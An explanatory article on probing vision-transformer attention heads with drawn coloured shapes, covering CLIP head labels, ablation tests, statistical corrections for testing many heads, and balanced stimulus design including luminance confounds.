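# Testing what attention heads in vision transformers respond to with synthetic images of coloured shapes

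## Attention heads and why they are tested with drawn shapes

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of square patches, which exchange information through attention. Many small units called attention heads carry out this exchange in parallel. For each patch, a head determines which other patches supply information and what information they supply. A head acquires its role during training instead of being assigned one in advance, so researchers have to find out afterwards what it responds to. One method is to give the model simple drawn images, such as a red circle on a flat grey field, and change one property of the drawing at a time.

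### From image to tokens

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network built for translating text. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ViT, which applies the transformer to images with as few changes as possible. The ViT cuts an image of H by W pixels into patches of P by P pixels, giving HW/P² patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. Each of these patches holds 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colour channels). The model multiplies them by a learned matrix to produce the patch's token, the vector that stands for the patch from then on.

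Splitting an image into a sequence of patches discards its layout, so the model adds a position embedding to each token, which is a learned vector specific to one place in the grid. These vectors hold no information about the layout before training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, nearby patches had similar position embeddings, and so did patches in the same row or column. Each token therefore combines position and content in one vector, and a head can give extra weight to the middle of the image regardless of what appears there.

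One more token, the class token, goes in front of the 196 patch tokens, bringing the total to 197. It gathers information about the whole image rather than representing a single patch, and its final state serves as the model's summary of the image.

The tokens then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and then a small network processes each token separately. Both steps add their results to the token's existing content. The common size, ViT-Base, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head takes information from, and found that even in the lowest layers, some heads covered most of the image while others took information from nearby patches.

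The information in a token also changes with depth. When a token enters the first layer, it contains only its own square of pixels and its position. A tomato 100 pixels wide is about six patches across, and a patch on its rim contains only a short piece of edge, so no token at that point contains the information that the whole tomato is round. A head that responds to roundness itself has to be in a later layer, after earlier layers have combined information from different patches.

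### The attention formula

Each head multiplies every token by three learned matrices and so gets three shorter vectors per token. The query expresses what the token should match, the key is what other tokens' queries match against, and the value is the content that the token can pass on. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation in one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, with one row per token, and d is the number of components in a key (64 in ViT-Base, which is 768 divided among 12 heads). The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, which is high when the query and key point in similar directions. Scores tend to be larger when d is larger, and dividing by √d offsets this. Softmax then turns each row of scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1.

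If one token's scores against three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. It then divides each result by their total, 11.11, to get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head multiplies each of the three value vectors by its weight and adds the results.

An attention weight is a token's share of the total attention, so it can fall even when the token itself has not changed. If the third score in the example rises from 0 to 2, the first weight drops from 0.67 to 0.42, although the first token is the same. When a head gives less weight to a red circle in one picture than in another, the cause may be the circle or something elsewhere in the picture that takes a larger share. The size of a weight also depends on the number of tokens. Attention spread evenly over 197 tokens would give each about 0.005, so a weight of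 0.05 on a single patch is ten times the even share.

### Where a head takes information from, and what it passes on

After mixing the values, the head multiplies the result by one more learned matrix and adds the product, called the head output, to the receiving token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the queries and keys determine which tokens supply the information, and the value and output matrices separately determine what information moves. They also showed that the heads in a layer work independently and add their outputs, so it makes sense to measure or remove one head at a time. Their experiments used small language models, but the same algebra applies to vision transformers. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) applied this decomposition to a vision model in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via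 Text-Based Decomposition*. They wrote each head's output to the class token as a sum over tokens, with each transformed token multiplied by its attention weight.

A large attention weight therefore need not mean a large effect. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2.0 to the sum, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

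Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that a large attention weight can have little effect if the vector it multiplies is short. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, a language model, and recorded the weights and the lengths of the transformed vectors. The marker that separates two passages received very large weights, but its vectors were short, which largely cancelled the effect of the weights. Across the heads, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for this marker and −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT processes text, so the effect may be stronger or weaker in a ViT.

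Most people nevertheless look at the weights, because they make good pictures. In *Investigating Vision Transformer representations*, a tutorial for the Keras software library, Gosthipaty and Paul (2022) overlay each head's attention weights for the class token on a photograph as a heatmap, and treat the weights as determining which part of the image is important. Such a map shows where the head takes its information from, but not how much arrives or what it is about. A head could pick out patches by their colour and pass on information about their location, so a name like "colour head" that fits its weights would be misleading about its output. The labels Gandelsman and colleagues gave to heads, such as "colors" and "shapes", describe outputs.

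### The models, and two tools for examining them

Most of the experiments on drawn shapes use ready-made models, which share nearly the same architecture and differ mainly in how their makers trained them:

- The ImageNet-supervised ViT learned to name the class of labelled photographs from ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, often after a first round on a larger version with 14 million images.
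- CLIP learned from 400 million images with accompanying text, a figure from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021); training raised the similarity between an image and its own text and lowered it for mismatched pairs.
- DINO learned without labels. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained one network to reproduce the output of a second for different crops of the same image, the second being a running average of the first.
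- DINOv2, which *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) names as DINO's direct successor, also learned without labels.
- MAE (masked autoencoder) learned to fill in the missing pixels of an image after its makers had hidden many of the patches.
- BEiT learned from hidden patches as well, but its target was a code from a fixed visual vocabulary in place of the pixels.

The way a model is trained affects what its heads attend to. Caron and colleagues turned the attention weights of DINO into object masks and compared them with the true outlines of the objects. The overlap was 45.9 per cent, against 27.3 per cent for a supervised ViT trained on the same images, according to *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025). So a finding about a head in one of these models can't be used to predict what the head with the same number does in another.

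Patch size also varies between models. *I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026) compared seven models with patches 14, 16 or 32 pixels wide, which divide a 224 × 224 pixel image into 256, 196 or 49 patches. A circle 64 pixels across is four patches wide in a model with 16-pixel patches and two patches wide in a model with 32-pixel patches.

Researchers in this area often use probes. A probe is a small classifier that they train on a model's internal vectors, without changing the model, to find out whether the vectors carry some piece of information, such as whether two patches belong to the same object. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it.

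Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over many images, so the head still contributes a typical vector, but one that no longer depends on the input image. If the model then does worse at a task, the image-specific part of the head's output was helping with it.

Gandelsman and colleagues used averages to replace the direct contributions that all but the last four attention layers make to CLIP's final summary, and classification accuracy hardly changed. This does not show that the early heads are unused, because they still passed information to the later ones. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) ablated the 144 heads of a CLIP model one by one and scored each version on a retrieval task. Some versions scored higher than the intact model, and removing one harmful head could raise the average score by up to 1.2 per cent.

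Also, a single head may not always be the right thing to examine. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on artificial sequences in which they had to track several hidden factors independently. The models kept the factors separate in their internal vectors, but the heads did not have to divide the work the same way, because only the heads' combined contribution mattered. These were sequence models, not ViTs, but a ViT head with no clear preference may still be part of a group that has one.

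### What a photograph leaves open

Suppose a head gives high weight to the patches of a ripe tomato on a kitchen table in one photograph after another. The head may be responding to redness, to roundness, to brightness if the tomato is lighter than the table, to the centre of the image, where the photographer put the tomato, or to food, and all five explanations predict the same heatmap.

Swapping the object helps only a little, because it usually changes several properties at once. A green tomato differs from a red one in colour and usually in brightness. A red rubber ball is not food, but it also has a different surface and seldom lies on a chopping board. Adding thousands more photographs makes the average more precise but does not separate properties that occur together in the world. Position is especially hard to separate because people tend to photograph things in the centre of the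 frame.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) documents this problem in tests of whether ViTs separate objects from their backgrounds. Probes did well on photographs, but the bias towards the centre was so strong that the researchers could not rule out a simple rule based on position. They therefore ran the same probes, without retraining, on drawn stimuli that each isolated one cue. To test whether being surrounded by background is enough to mark something as an object, they drew random shapes covering either 8 to 25 per cent or 50 to 60 per cent of the image, keeping the smaller shapes off the centre. The probes still worked on these images and on others that tested convexity. Texture, recognisable objects and central position could not explain this success. The researchers tested whole models, not single heads, but the same reasoning applies to heads.

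### The drawn alternative and its price

A drawn test image usually shows one plain shape on a plain background. The researcher changes one property and keeps the rest fixed. A red circle and a green circle of equal brightness, in the same place and at the same size, differ only in colour. A circle and a square of equal area and colour test roundness, and moving the same red circle into a corner tests position. A plain shape cannot represent "food", but the drawings can still provide indirect evidence about it. If the head gives a plain red circle as much weight as it gave the tomato, it does not need food to respond. A trained ViT in normal use also produces the same attention weights each time it processes the same image, so any difference in weights between two drawings comes from the drawings themselves.

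Researchers who study language models can often make a comparable change by swapping one word for another. But image patches don't come from a fixed dictionary, as Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) note in *Prisma*, so someone has to draw the alternatives.

The drawback of drawn shapes is that the model was not trained on such images. ImageNet consists of photographs. The 400 million images used to train CLIP came from the internet and surely include some logos and diagrams, but a lone circle on a plain grey background must be rare even there. In a drawing with a circle 64 pixels wide, roughly 180 of the 196 patches are identical apart from their position. This hardly ever happens in a photograph, and it can by itself change where attention goes. The head may therefore respond to the circle in a way that it never does to ordinary images. A missing response is even harder to interpret.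 If a head gives high weight to ripe tomatoes and none to red circles, it may not respond to colour at all, or it may respond to red only on a surface with the gloss and shading of a real object.

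## Turning a claim about a head into a testable prediction

A claim that a head responds to colour or shape usually begins with a pattern someone noticed in a trained model. The best-known set of these claims comes from Gandelsman and colleagues, who described CLIP's heads with short English texts in 2023. It takes some work to turn a label such as "colors" into a prediction that a test with a drawing of a red circle could disprove.

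### Describing a head with texts

CLIP suits this kind of description because its image encoder and its text encoder produce vectors in the same space. To classify an image, the model compares the image's vector with the vectors of texts like "An image of a dog" and picks the closest. The image's vector is the final class token multiplied by a learned matrix P. Every layer adds its result to the class token, so the final token is a sum, and multiplying each part of the sum by P and adding the products gives the same vector. For one head and one patch, the part is

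c = P (α W z)

Here z is the patch's token as it enters the layer, α is the class token's attention weight on that patch, and W combines the head's value and output matrices. Summing c over all tokens gives the head's total contribution to the image's vector. The dot product of this contribution with a text's vector measures how far the head moved the image's representation towards that text.

The model that Gandelsman and colleagues labelled is a ViT-L with 24 layers of 16 heads, numbered from 0, whose makers trained it on a public dataset called LAION-2B. Replacing the direct contributions of all the small networks between the attention layers with averages lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25 to 74.12 per cent. With the early attention layers already set aside, the researchers labelled the 64 heads in layers 20 to 23. Their algorithm, TEXTSPAN, handles one head at a time:

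1. It takes the head's contributions for many images and the vectors of 3,498 candidate texts.
2. For each text, it computes the dot product with every image's contribution, and it selects the text for which these numbers vary most from image to image.
3. It subtracts the part that lies along the selected text from all the contributions and all the texts, so the next text has to account for something new.
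4. It repeats the selection, up to 60 times in the main experiments.

A head is therefore labelled with a text about red when its output varies along the "red" direction from image to image. A head that pushed every image equally towards red would not get that label. The labels also depend on the pool of texts, which ChatGPT wrote. The researchers first asked it for general image descriptions, then, after seeing the first results, for more texts of the kinds that had been chosen, such as colours and letters. The added texts allow finer descriptions of colour heads, but they probably also make colour texts more likely to be chosen.

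| Head | Property | Some of its top five texts |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
| Layer 21, head 9 | Colour | "Photograph with a blue color palette", "Image with a purple color" |
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shape | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Geographical location | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
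| Layer 22, head 8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter D" |
| Layer 22, head 6 | Animals | "Curious wildlife", "An image with dogs" |

Location here means where someone took the photograph, so moving a drawn circle into a corner would not test it. Of the two colour heads, layer 22 head 11 may mainly separate colourful pictures from colourless ones, since four of its five top texts concern grey, sepia, white, or black and white, and red comes last. It could then distinguish a red circle from a grey one but still fail to distinguish red from blue. The top texts for the other colour head, layer 21 head 9, name particular hues, so red against blue is a fairer test for that head.

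### How good the evidence for the labels is

Gandelsman and colleagues first checked whether the texts together captured what the heads contribute. They replaced each late head's contribution with the part that its 60 texts could express, and everything else with averages. The model still classified 72.77 per cent of ImageNet images correctly. Accuracy was lower with pools of common English words or random vectors, at every size they tried. This supports the 60 texts as a set, but it is weak evidence for a one-word label based on the top five.

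To check individual labels, they mostly relied on retrieved images. The photographs on which a head's contribution best matched a text fit that text. They also ranked photographs by similarity to one starting picture, using only a single head's contributions. The nearest neighbours showed black-and-white objects when they used a colour head, and two objects when they used a counting head. They judged all these matches by eye and used only photographs.

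The researchers put the location labels to a harder test using Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs of water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land. The background often misleads CLIP. They mean-ablated the direct contributions of all heads they had labelled as concerning location. Accuracy in the worst group, land birds over water, rose from 47.7 to 72.9 per cent. Ablating ten random heads raised it to 57.7 per cent in the best of five attempts. The gain from ablating location heads was smaller in a larger model, ViT-H, where worst-group accuracy rose from 37.2 to 43.3 per cent. The paper has no comparable ablation for colour or shape heads.

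The researchers acknowledged that they measured only what a head adds directly to the final class token, so they would miss a head that passes colour information to a later head. They also acknowledged that many heads had no clear theme. Such a head may have no coherent role, may respond to something that no text in the pool described, or may have a role only together with other heads.

### What later work did with the method

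*Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) measured how well a head's texts fit together. ChatGPT proposed one concept for each head's five texts, and three language models then judged whether each text matched it. The head's score, from 0 to 5, is the number of texts that all three models judged to match. A "People" head whose texts included a man, a woman and a young person scored 5, while a "Textures" head with "Serene beach sunset" among its texts scored at most 1.

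Removing the consistent heads, which scored 5, usually did more damage than removing the inconsistent ones, which scored 0 or 1. In OpenAI's ViT-B with 16-pixel patches, accuracy on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset fell from 78.1 to 63.9 per cent without the consistent heads and to 76.4 without the inconsistent ones. In the version trained on LAION data, accuracy on the same dataset fell from 82.8 to 78.9 per cent without the consistent heads, but further, to 75.4, without the inconsistent ones. A consistent description is therefore some indication that a head matters, but the score measures agreement among texts, and a head could matter for a reason that its texts don't mention. Labels also need to include the exact model, because heads with the same number can have different descriptions in different models. Layer 22 head 10 is an "Animals" head in one of the models of Madasu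 and colleagues, but its texts are about yellow, orange and pink in the ViT-L of Gandelsman and colleagues.

A head can only receive a label that is in the pool of texts. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) therefore added 42 occupations and 6 demographic categories to the general texts, so that the possible labels for each head included "female person" and "dancer" as well as colours.

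In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) studied models that generate text and started from the property instead. They took a list of words for a concept, such as colours or country names, and ranked heads by how much of their variation those words could explain. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes the underlying algorithm as related to TEXTSPAN. Starting from the property is closer to a test because the researcher fixes the claim before seeing which heads fit it.

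### Four meanings of "responds to red"

Someone might conclude from a set of heatmaps or texts that a head responds to red. This claim can mean at least four things, and one can be true of a head without the others. Two sets of drawings can distinguish these meanings. The first set is a picture of a red circle and a blue circle of equal size and brightness, side by side on grey, and a copy with the colours swapped. The second is a pair of pictures with a single circle each, red in one and blue in the other.

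| What the claim may mean | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Patches attend to patches of the same colour | Red patches give more weight to red patches than to blue ones, and blue patches do the reverse | Red patches give a blue circle as much weight as an equally distant red one |
| All patches attend to red patches | Grey, blue and red patches all give the red circle more weight than the blue one | Grey patches weight both circles equally, or the extra weight stays in the same place when the colours change places |
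| The head's output carries colour | A probe on the head output tells red circles from blue ones at positions and sizes absent from its training images | The probe does no better than guessing |
| The model's answer depends on the head | After mean ablation, CLIP matches the red circle less clearly to "a red circle" over "a blue circle" | The preference stays the same |

A circle 64 pixels wide that lines up with the grid of 16-pixel patches touches 16 patches, but only four lie wholly inside it. If attention were spread evenly, those 16 patches would receive about 0.08 of the total. A head that attends to red patches should give the red circle clearly more than this, and more than it gives the blue one.

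Testing whether patches attend to their own colour requires a second circle of the same colour. All the patches of a single red circle are neighbours, so a head that attends to nearby patches would pass. If a second red circle is as far from the first as the blue one is, distance can't explain why the first circle's patches attend more to the second red circle than to the blue one. A colour-matching head is not specific to red, since it would also match blue with blue and green with green. The grey patches distinguish it from a head that attends to red from everywhere, because in a colour-matching head they attend to other grey patches.

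A head may also give the red and blue circles the same weight and still pass on their colour, because the value vectors of red and blue patches differ. In that case, the claim that all patches attend to red is false, but the claim that the head's output carries colour still holds. In CLIP, a researcher can replace the probe with a dot product between the head's contribution and the embedding of a text such as "Image with a red color". DINO and MAE have no text encoder, so a researcher has to use the probe for them.

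The claim about the model's answer is the most demanding and also the easiest to reject wrongly. At least three heads in the ViT-L have mainly colour texts, and if one of them stops contributing, the others may supply enough for the same answer. An unchanged preference refutes the claim that the answer depends on this head alone. The test also needs a comparison task, such as telling a circle from a square, because an ablation that damages both tasks equally says nothing particular about colour. (Other interventions, on the head or on its input, have controls of their own.)

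The colour and shape labels that Gandelsman and colleagues gave to heads are claims only about the heads' output, while their location labels also apply to the model's answers, since the ablation on Waterbirds tested the heads' effect on those answers. The label "red" also needs narrowing, because a head could respond to hue or to brightness, and these need separate measurements.

### The form of an object and the form of a letter

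"Shape" has the same four meanings, though patches can match each other by shape only in later layers. The property itself is also ambiguous. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes semantic shape, the form by which a model recognises an object, from lexical shape, the form of written letters. In its example, CLIP classifies a photograph of a cat with the word "Goose" on it as a goose. The paper finds that one of the two kinds of shape clearly dominates in many of CLIP's late heads.

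Drawn stimuli can be ambiguous because some simple shapes look like capital letters. A thin ring is also an O, and a triangle without its top side is a V. If a head's output distinguishes a ring from a square outline, the head may be sensitive to roundness or to the letter O.

Drawing a half-disc at two angles is one way to test whether a head responds to shape or to letters. With its straight side vertical and on the left, the half-disc looks like a D, and after a quarter turn it looks like an arch. A head whose output encodes shape should group both versions with other half-discs. A letter head should group only the D version with printed Ds in various typefaces. The letter explanation fails if the head's outputs for the two versions are nearly the same and are no closer to its outputs for printed Ds than to those for printed Fs. Turning the drawing also changes the direction of its edges,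 so the test needs a control that stays the same letter when turned, such as an X.

### Chance findings among many heads

A ViT always gives the same output for a given image, so the uncertainty in these tests comes from the choice of images. A head may attend more to red circles than to blue ones in 20 drawings only because of where the circles fell on the patch grid, so the test checks whether the difference would persist in other drawings of the same kind. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the head did not distinguish the two colours.

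At the usual 5 per cent threshold, a head that does not respond to colour still has a 1 in 20 chance of passing the test. ViT-Base has 144 heads, so a researcher who tests them all can expect 144 × 0.05, or about 7, false positives even if none of them responds to colour. For the 384 heads of a ViT-L, the number is about 19. Testing five properties instead of one multiplies these numbers by five. A researcher who searches all the heads for the best-looking one to describe is therefore almost certain to find at least one that passes by chance.

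One remedy is a stricter threshold of 0.05 / 144, or about 0.00035, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5 per cent but may miss real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth one with k × 0.05 / 144, so the tenth is compared with about 0.0035. It then accepts every result up to the last one whose p-value is no larger than its threshold. Yasser and colleagues applied this correction to 42 tests, one per profession, of whether CLIP's predictions differed between men and women, and 19 remained significant.

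The other remedy is to choose heads on one set of images and test them on a second set. Of the 7 heads that pass by chance in the first round, we would expect fewer than one to pass again. The second set also gives a fairer estimate of the effect size, because the top score among 144 heads is usually due partly to luck. The new drawings need different positions, sizes and shades, since moving every circle by a pixel would largely repeat the first test.

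Basile and colleagues looked for heads that produce country names in the language model Mistral-7B. They ranked the heads on training questions, then reversed the sign of the top eight heads' output and measured the effect on separate questions. This noticeably lowered the model's score on questions whose answer is a country, and lowered it less on other questions. Doing the same to ten random sets of eight heads from the same layers had no significant effect.

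Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of two thresholds for selecting heads and kept the one that most reduced gender bias without lowering accuracy, using the same measure of bias that they then reported. They acknowledge the risk of circularity and answer, among other things, that random heads from the same layers did not produce the same reduction. This only partly addresses the risk, because they compared the best of 2,400 combinations with the average of ten random sets. Some of the reported drop in bias, from 0.381 to 0.362 on a scale from 0 to 1, may therefore come from the search itself. A stricter comparison uses the best random result, as Gandelsman and colleagues did with five attempts on Waterbirds.

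Held-out images protect against luck in the choice of drawings, but they can't show whether any network of this design would produce the same effect. To check that, researchers need to run the same tests on an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random starting weights. Red and blue patches have different pixel values, and multiplying those values by a random matrix usually leaves them different. A probe could therefore read colour from many heads in an untrained network, even on new drawings. A random head may also happen to give red patches slightly more attention than blue ones in every picture. So researchers should test whether a trained head's effect is larger than those in untrained networks. Twenty sets of random weights for ViT-Base give 2,880 heads for comparison, enough to see how large an effect can get without training.

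Almost any trained head will look selective compared with this baseline, because starting weights are usually small and make attention nearly even. A useful second comparison is to shuffle the trained weights within each matrix, which keeps their overall size but destroys what the model learned.

Synthetic images are easy to generate in large numbers, and with 50,000 circles, a difference of 0.0001 in attention weight can be highly statistically significant but have no practical effect. The prediction should therefore include a minimum effect size, for example that the red circle receives at least twice the weight of the blue one.

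### A test of the animal head

*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2026) formally tested one of the labels that Gandelsman and colleagues gave to attention heads. The label was for layer 22 head 6 of CLIP ViT-L/14, whose texts are about wildlife, birds, dogs and cats. Because the earlier paper had singled out this head, Bashari, Lee and colleagues had one hypothesis to test instead of 384.

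They scored each image using the text "a photo of an animal". For each patch, they computed the dot product between the text's vector and the patch's contribution through the head, then averaged the absolute values over all patches. The null hypothesis was that the scores have the same distribution for images with and without animals. The test statistic was the difference between the two average scores, divided by its estimated standard error. To get a p-value, they shuffled the labels "animal" and "non-animal" among the images 10,000 times and checked how often shuffling gave a difference as large as the real one in the predicted direction.

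The real images came from six ImageNet classes: Labrador retriever, English springer spaniel and kuvasz for the animals, and lighter, tennis ball and stinkhorn, a fungus, for the rest. The researchers wanted to know whether generated images could help when real ones are scarce, so they also had the image generator FLUX.1 produce 2,000 pictures of each class. Their procedure rejects the null hypothesis in either of two cases:

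- The real images alone justify rejection at the 10 per cent level.
- The real and generated images together justify it at 10 per cent, and the real images alone justify it at 15 per cent.

In both cases, the real images must pass the test at the 15 per cent level or a stricter one, so the false positive rate cannot exceed 15 per cent, however misleading the generated images are.

The test rejected the null hypothesis well over 10 per cent of the time. Adding 100 generated images raised the rejection rate when there were few real ones. With 45 or more real images, the rate was close to 100 per cent with or without the generated images. To check for false positives, the researchers compared two groups of non-animal classes, such as tennis balls and fungi. The rejection rate stayed below 10 per cent both with real images alone and with the combined procedure. With generated images alone, the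 test very often found a difference that real photographs did not show.

The result supports a claim about the head's output, but not about where the head attends or whether CLIP needs the head to recognise an animal. Because the score uses absolute values, a patch that pushes strongly away from "animal" raises it as much as one that pushes towards it. All three animal classes are dogs, so a head that responds to dogs, fur or faces could give the same result. The experiment covers only one head, so neighbouring heads might score just as well.

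More generated images would not settle these questions, because they imitate photographs instead of showing plain shapes. A generated Labrador has fur, eyes and probably a lawn behind it, and the generator determines how these features vary together.

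## Drawing a balanced set of shape images

Whoever writes a program to draw shapes chooses every property of each picture, and so chooses which properties change together. If the program draws only red circles and blue squares, colour predicts shape perfectly, and either could explain a head's response, as with the tomato photographs. Colour and shape are then confounds of each other, and removing confounds is most of the work of drawing test images.

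### Holding constant, counterbalancing and randomising

The researcher begins with the property under test, such as the object's colour, and lists everything else that could differ between two pictures. Even for a plain shape the list is long: form, area, edge length, position, orientation, brightness, background, number of objects, edge smoothing and file format. There are three ways to treat each item:

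- Holding it constant gives it the same value in every image.
- Counterbalancing combines its values equally often with each value of the tested property, so that neither predicts the other.
- Randomising lets chance pick its value for each image, which removes any link on average but not necessarily in a small set.

*Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) describes a set with 50 images for each type of shape (circles, triangles, rectangles, stars and polygons). Only the shape and the number of objects vary, and the object colour, background, location, image size and file type stay the same. File type matters because JPEG compression alters pixel values near sharp edges, while PNG keeps them exact. Such a set is easy to check, but its results apply only to that one colour and location. The number of objects also needs care,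 because three stars have three times the coloured area of one.

### A design with 324 images

To test whether a head responds to an object's colour regardless of its shape, a researcher could use four shapes (circle, square, triangle and plus sign), three object colours (red, green and blue), three grey backgrounds and nine positions in a three-by-three grid. A full factorial design, which includes every combination once, takes 4 × 3 × 3 × 9 = 324 images. Each colour appears in 108 images, each shape in 81, and each coloured shape, such as the red circle, in 27.

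Every red image has a blue partner with the same shape, background and position, which makes 108 pairs that differ only in colour. For each pair, the researcher subtracts the head's response to the blue image from its response to the red one, then averages the differences. The same 324 images contain 81 circle–square pairs, so the researcher can test a claim about shape without drawing new ones.

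The design also reveals interactions, in which the effect of one property depends on another. For example, a head might give extra weight to red only on the darkest background. The difference would then be large in the 36 pairs with that background and zero in the other 72, but the average over all 108 would misleadingly look like a weak preference for red on every background.

The drawback is that the number of images multiplies with each added property. Adding three sizes, three brightness levels and four orientations would raise 324 images to 11,664. The researcher can drop some combinations and still keep the set balanced. To do this, the researcher numbers the colours 0 to 2 and the positions 0 to 8, adds the two numbers, and uses the remainder after division by three to choose the background. This takes only 108 images, and each background still occurs equally often with every shape,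 every colour and every position. But a red circle and a blue circle in the same place now always have different backgrounds, so no two images differ only in colour, and comparisons between colours are fair only on average.

In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) combined six colours, six shapes and 81 positions in every possible way, which gave 2,916 images. The positions were nine main locations (the centre, the corners and the middles of the sides), each with small shifts. They then averaged the internal vectors of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, over all the images of each coloured shape. Every coloured shape appeared in the same 81 positions, so differences between these averages could not come from position.

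Results from a balanced set of images may not carry over to photographs. When Savietto and colleagues replaced the "red" part of a model's vectors with "blue", the model described a red rose in a photograph as blue. When they applied the same method to shape, it worked in only 19.7, 1.1 and 25.8 per cent of attempts on photographs in the three models. The researchers suggest that isolated, uniform shapes are too unlike the forms of natural objects.

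Pictures with several objects need a further kind of balance. For a second set, of 4,752 images, Savietto and colleagues chose a target such as a red square and put it in exactly half of the pictures, among 2 to 40 other objects. They also controlled how many of the other objects shared the target's colour or shape. If none did, any patch of red would reveal the target, and a model could find it without combining colour and shape.

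### What random sampling leaves uneven

In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) left the balance to chance. They drew 500 images, each with one to five objects, with features sampled at random from five shapes, six colours and five positions. In CLIP ViT-L/14, they studied neurons, the single units of the small networks between attention layers, instead of heads. For each of 24,576 neurons, they took the 30 images with the highest activation and counted how often each of the 16 features occurred in them. They then picked out the neurons with the most uneven counts. One neuron in layer 16 had mostly circles, squares and pink objects in its top images, which the researchers took as evidence that a single neuron can represent several features.

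There are 5 × 6 × 5 = 150 combinations of shape, colour and position. If the pictures contain three objects on average, the set has about 1,500 objects, or ten per combination. If the objects are drawn at random, five or six combinations would still have fewer than 4 examples or more than 16.

The shortage is worse for pictures with one object, which matter most because the top images of the selective neurons mainly showed a single object. If a picture were equally likely to have one, two, three, four or five objects, about 100 pictures would have one object, and roughly half of the 150 combinations would never appear alone. About 17 of these pictures would show a red object. Three or four of the 17 should be circles, but there could easily be six. A neuron that responds only to red would then seem to respond to circles as well.

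The counts are also not adjusted for how common each feature is. With five shapes and six colours, any one shape appears more often than any one colour, so even an unselective neuron will tend to have more circles than red objects among its top images. Dividing each count by the feature's frequency in the whole set would correct this. Chance findings are also likely among 24,576 neurons, as they are in a search through many heads.

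Drawing each of the 150 combinations alone three times would have taken 450 images, fewer than the 500 actually used. Random sampling works better within a balanced design, where the researcher fixes the main combinations and randomizes only the exact position or size within each.

### Colour and brightness

Changing an object from green to blue usually also makes it darker. The standard measure is luminance, the amount of light weighted by the sensitivity of the human eye. For ordinary computer screens it is

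Y = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

where R, G and B are the amounts of red, green and blue light, from 0 to 1. Pure green therefore has about ten times the luminance of pure blue. The values in an image file run from 0 to 255 and are not proportional to light: a stored value of 128 gives only about 22 per cent of the light of 255. The program has to convert stored values to linear light before it applies the weights.

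Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, published the exact colours of their shapes, which they drew on a light grey background with a stored value of 200 in each channel and a luminance of 0.58. Applying the formula to these colours gives the following values:

| Object colour | Stored values (R, G, B) | Luminance | Difference from background |
|---|---|---|---|
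| Blue | 60, 60, 220 | 0.09 | −0.48 |
| Purple | 160, 60, 200 | 0.15 | −0.43 |
| Red | 220, 60, 60 | 0.19 | −0.39 |
| Green | 60, 180, 60 | 0.34 | −0.24 |
| Cyan | 60, 200, 200 | 0.46 | −0.11 |
| Yellow | 220, 220, 60 | 0.67 | +0.09 |

Yellow has seven times the luminance of blue and is the only colour lighter than the background. Chung and Kim were testing arrangement, so this did not directly affect their question. But if someone used these drawings to look for heads that respond to colour, a head that responds to dark patches would seem to respond most strongly to blue.

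Their main test shows how a colour cue can remain after an attempt to remove it. A model had to choose, from four pictures, the one with the same shapes in the same places as a first picture. The right answer never shared a colour with the first picture, so matching colours could not lead to it. Guessing would give 25 per cent, but 21 of the 26 image encoders scored lower, and CLIP's ViT-B/16 scored 13.8 per cent. Scores this low suggest that something made the models favour the wrong pictures. Colour may be the reason, because the published rules exclude the first picture's colours from the right answer but not from the wrong ones.

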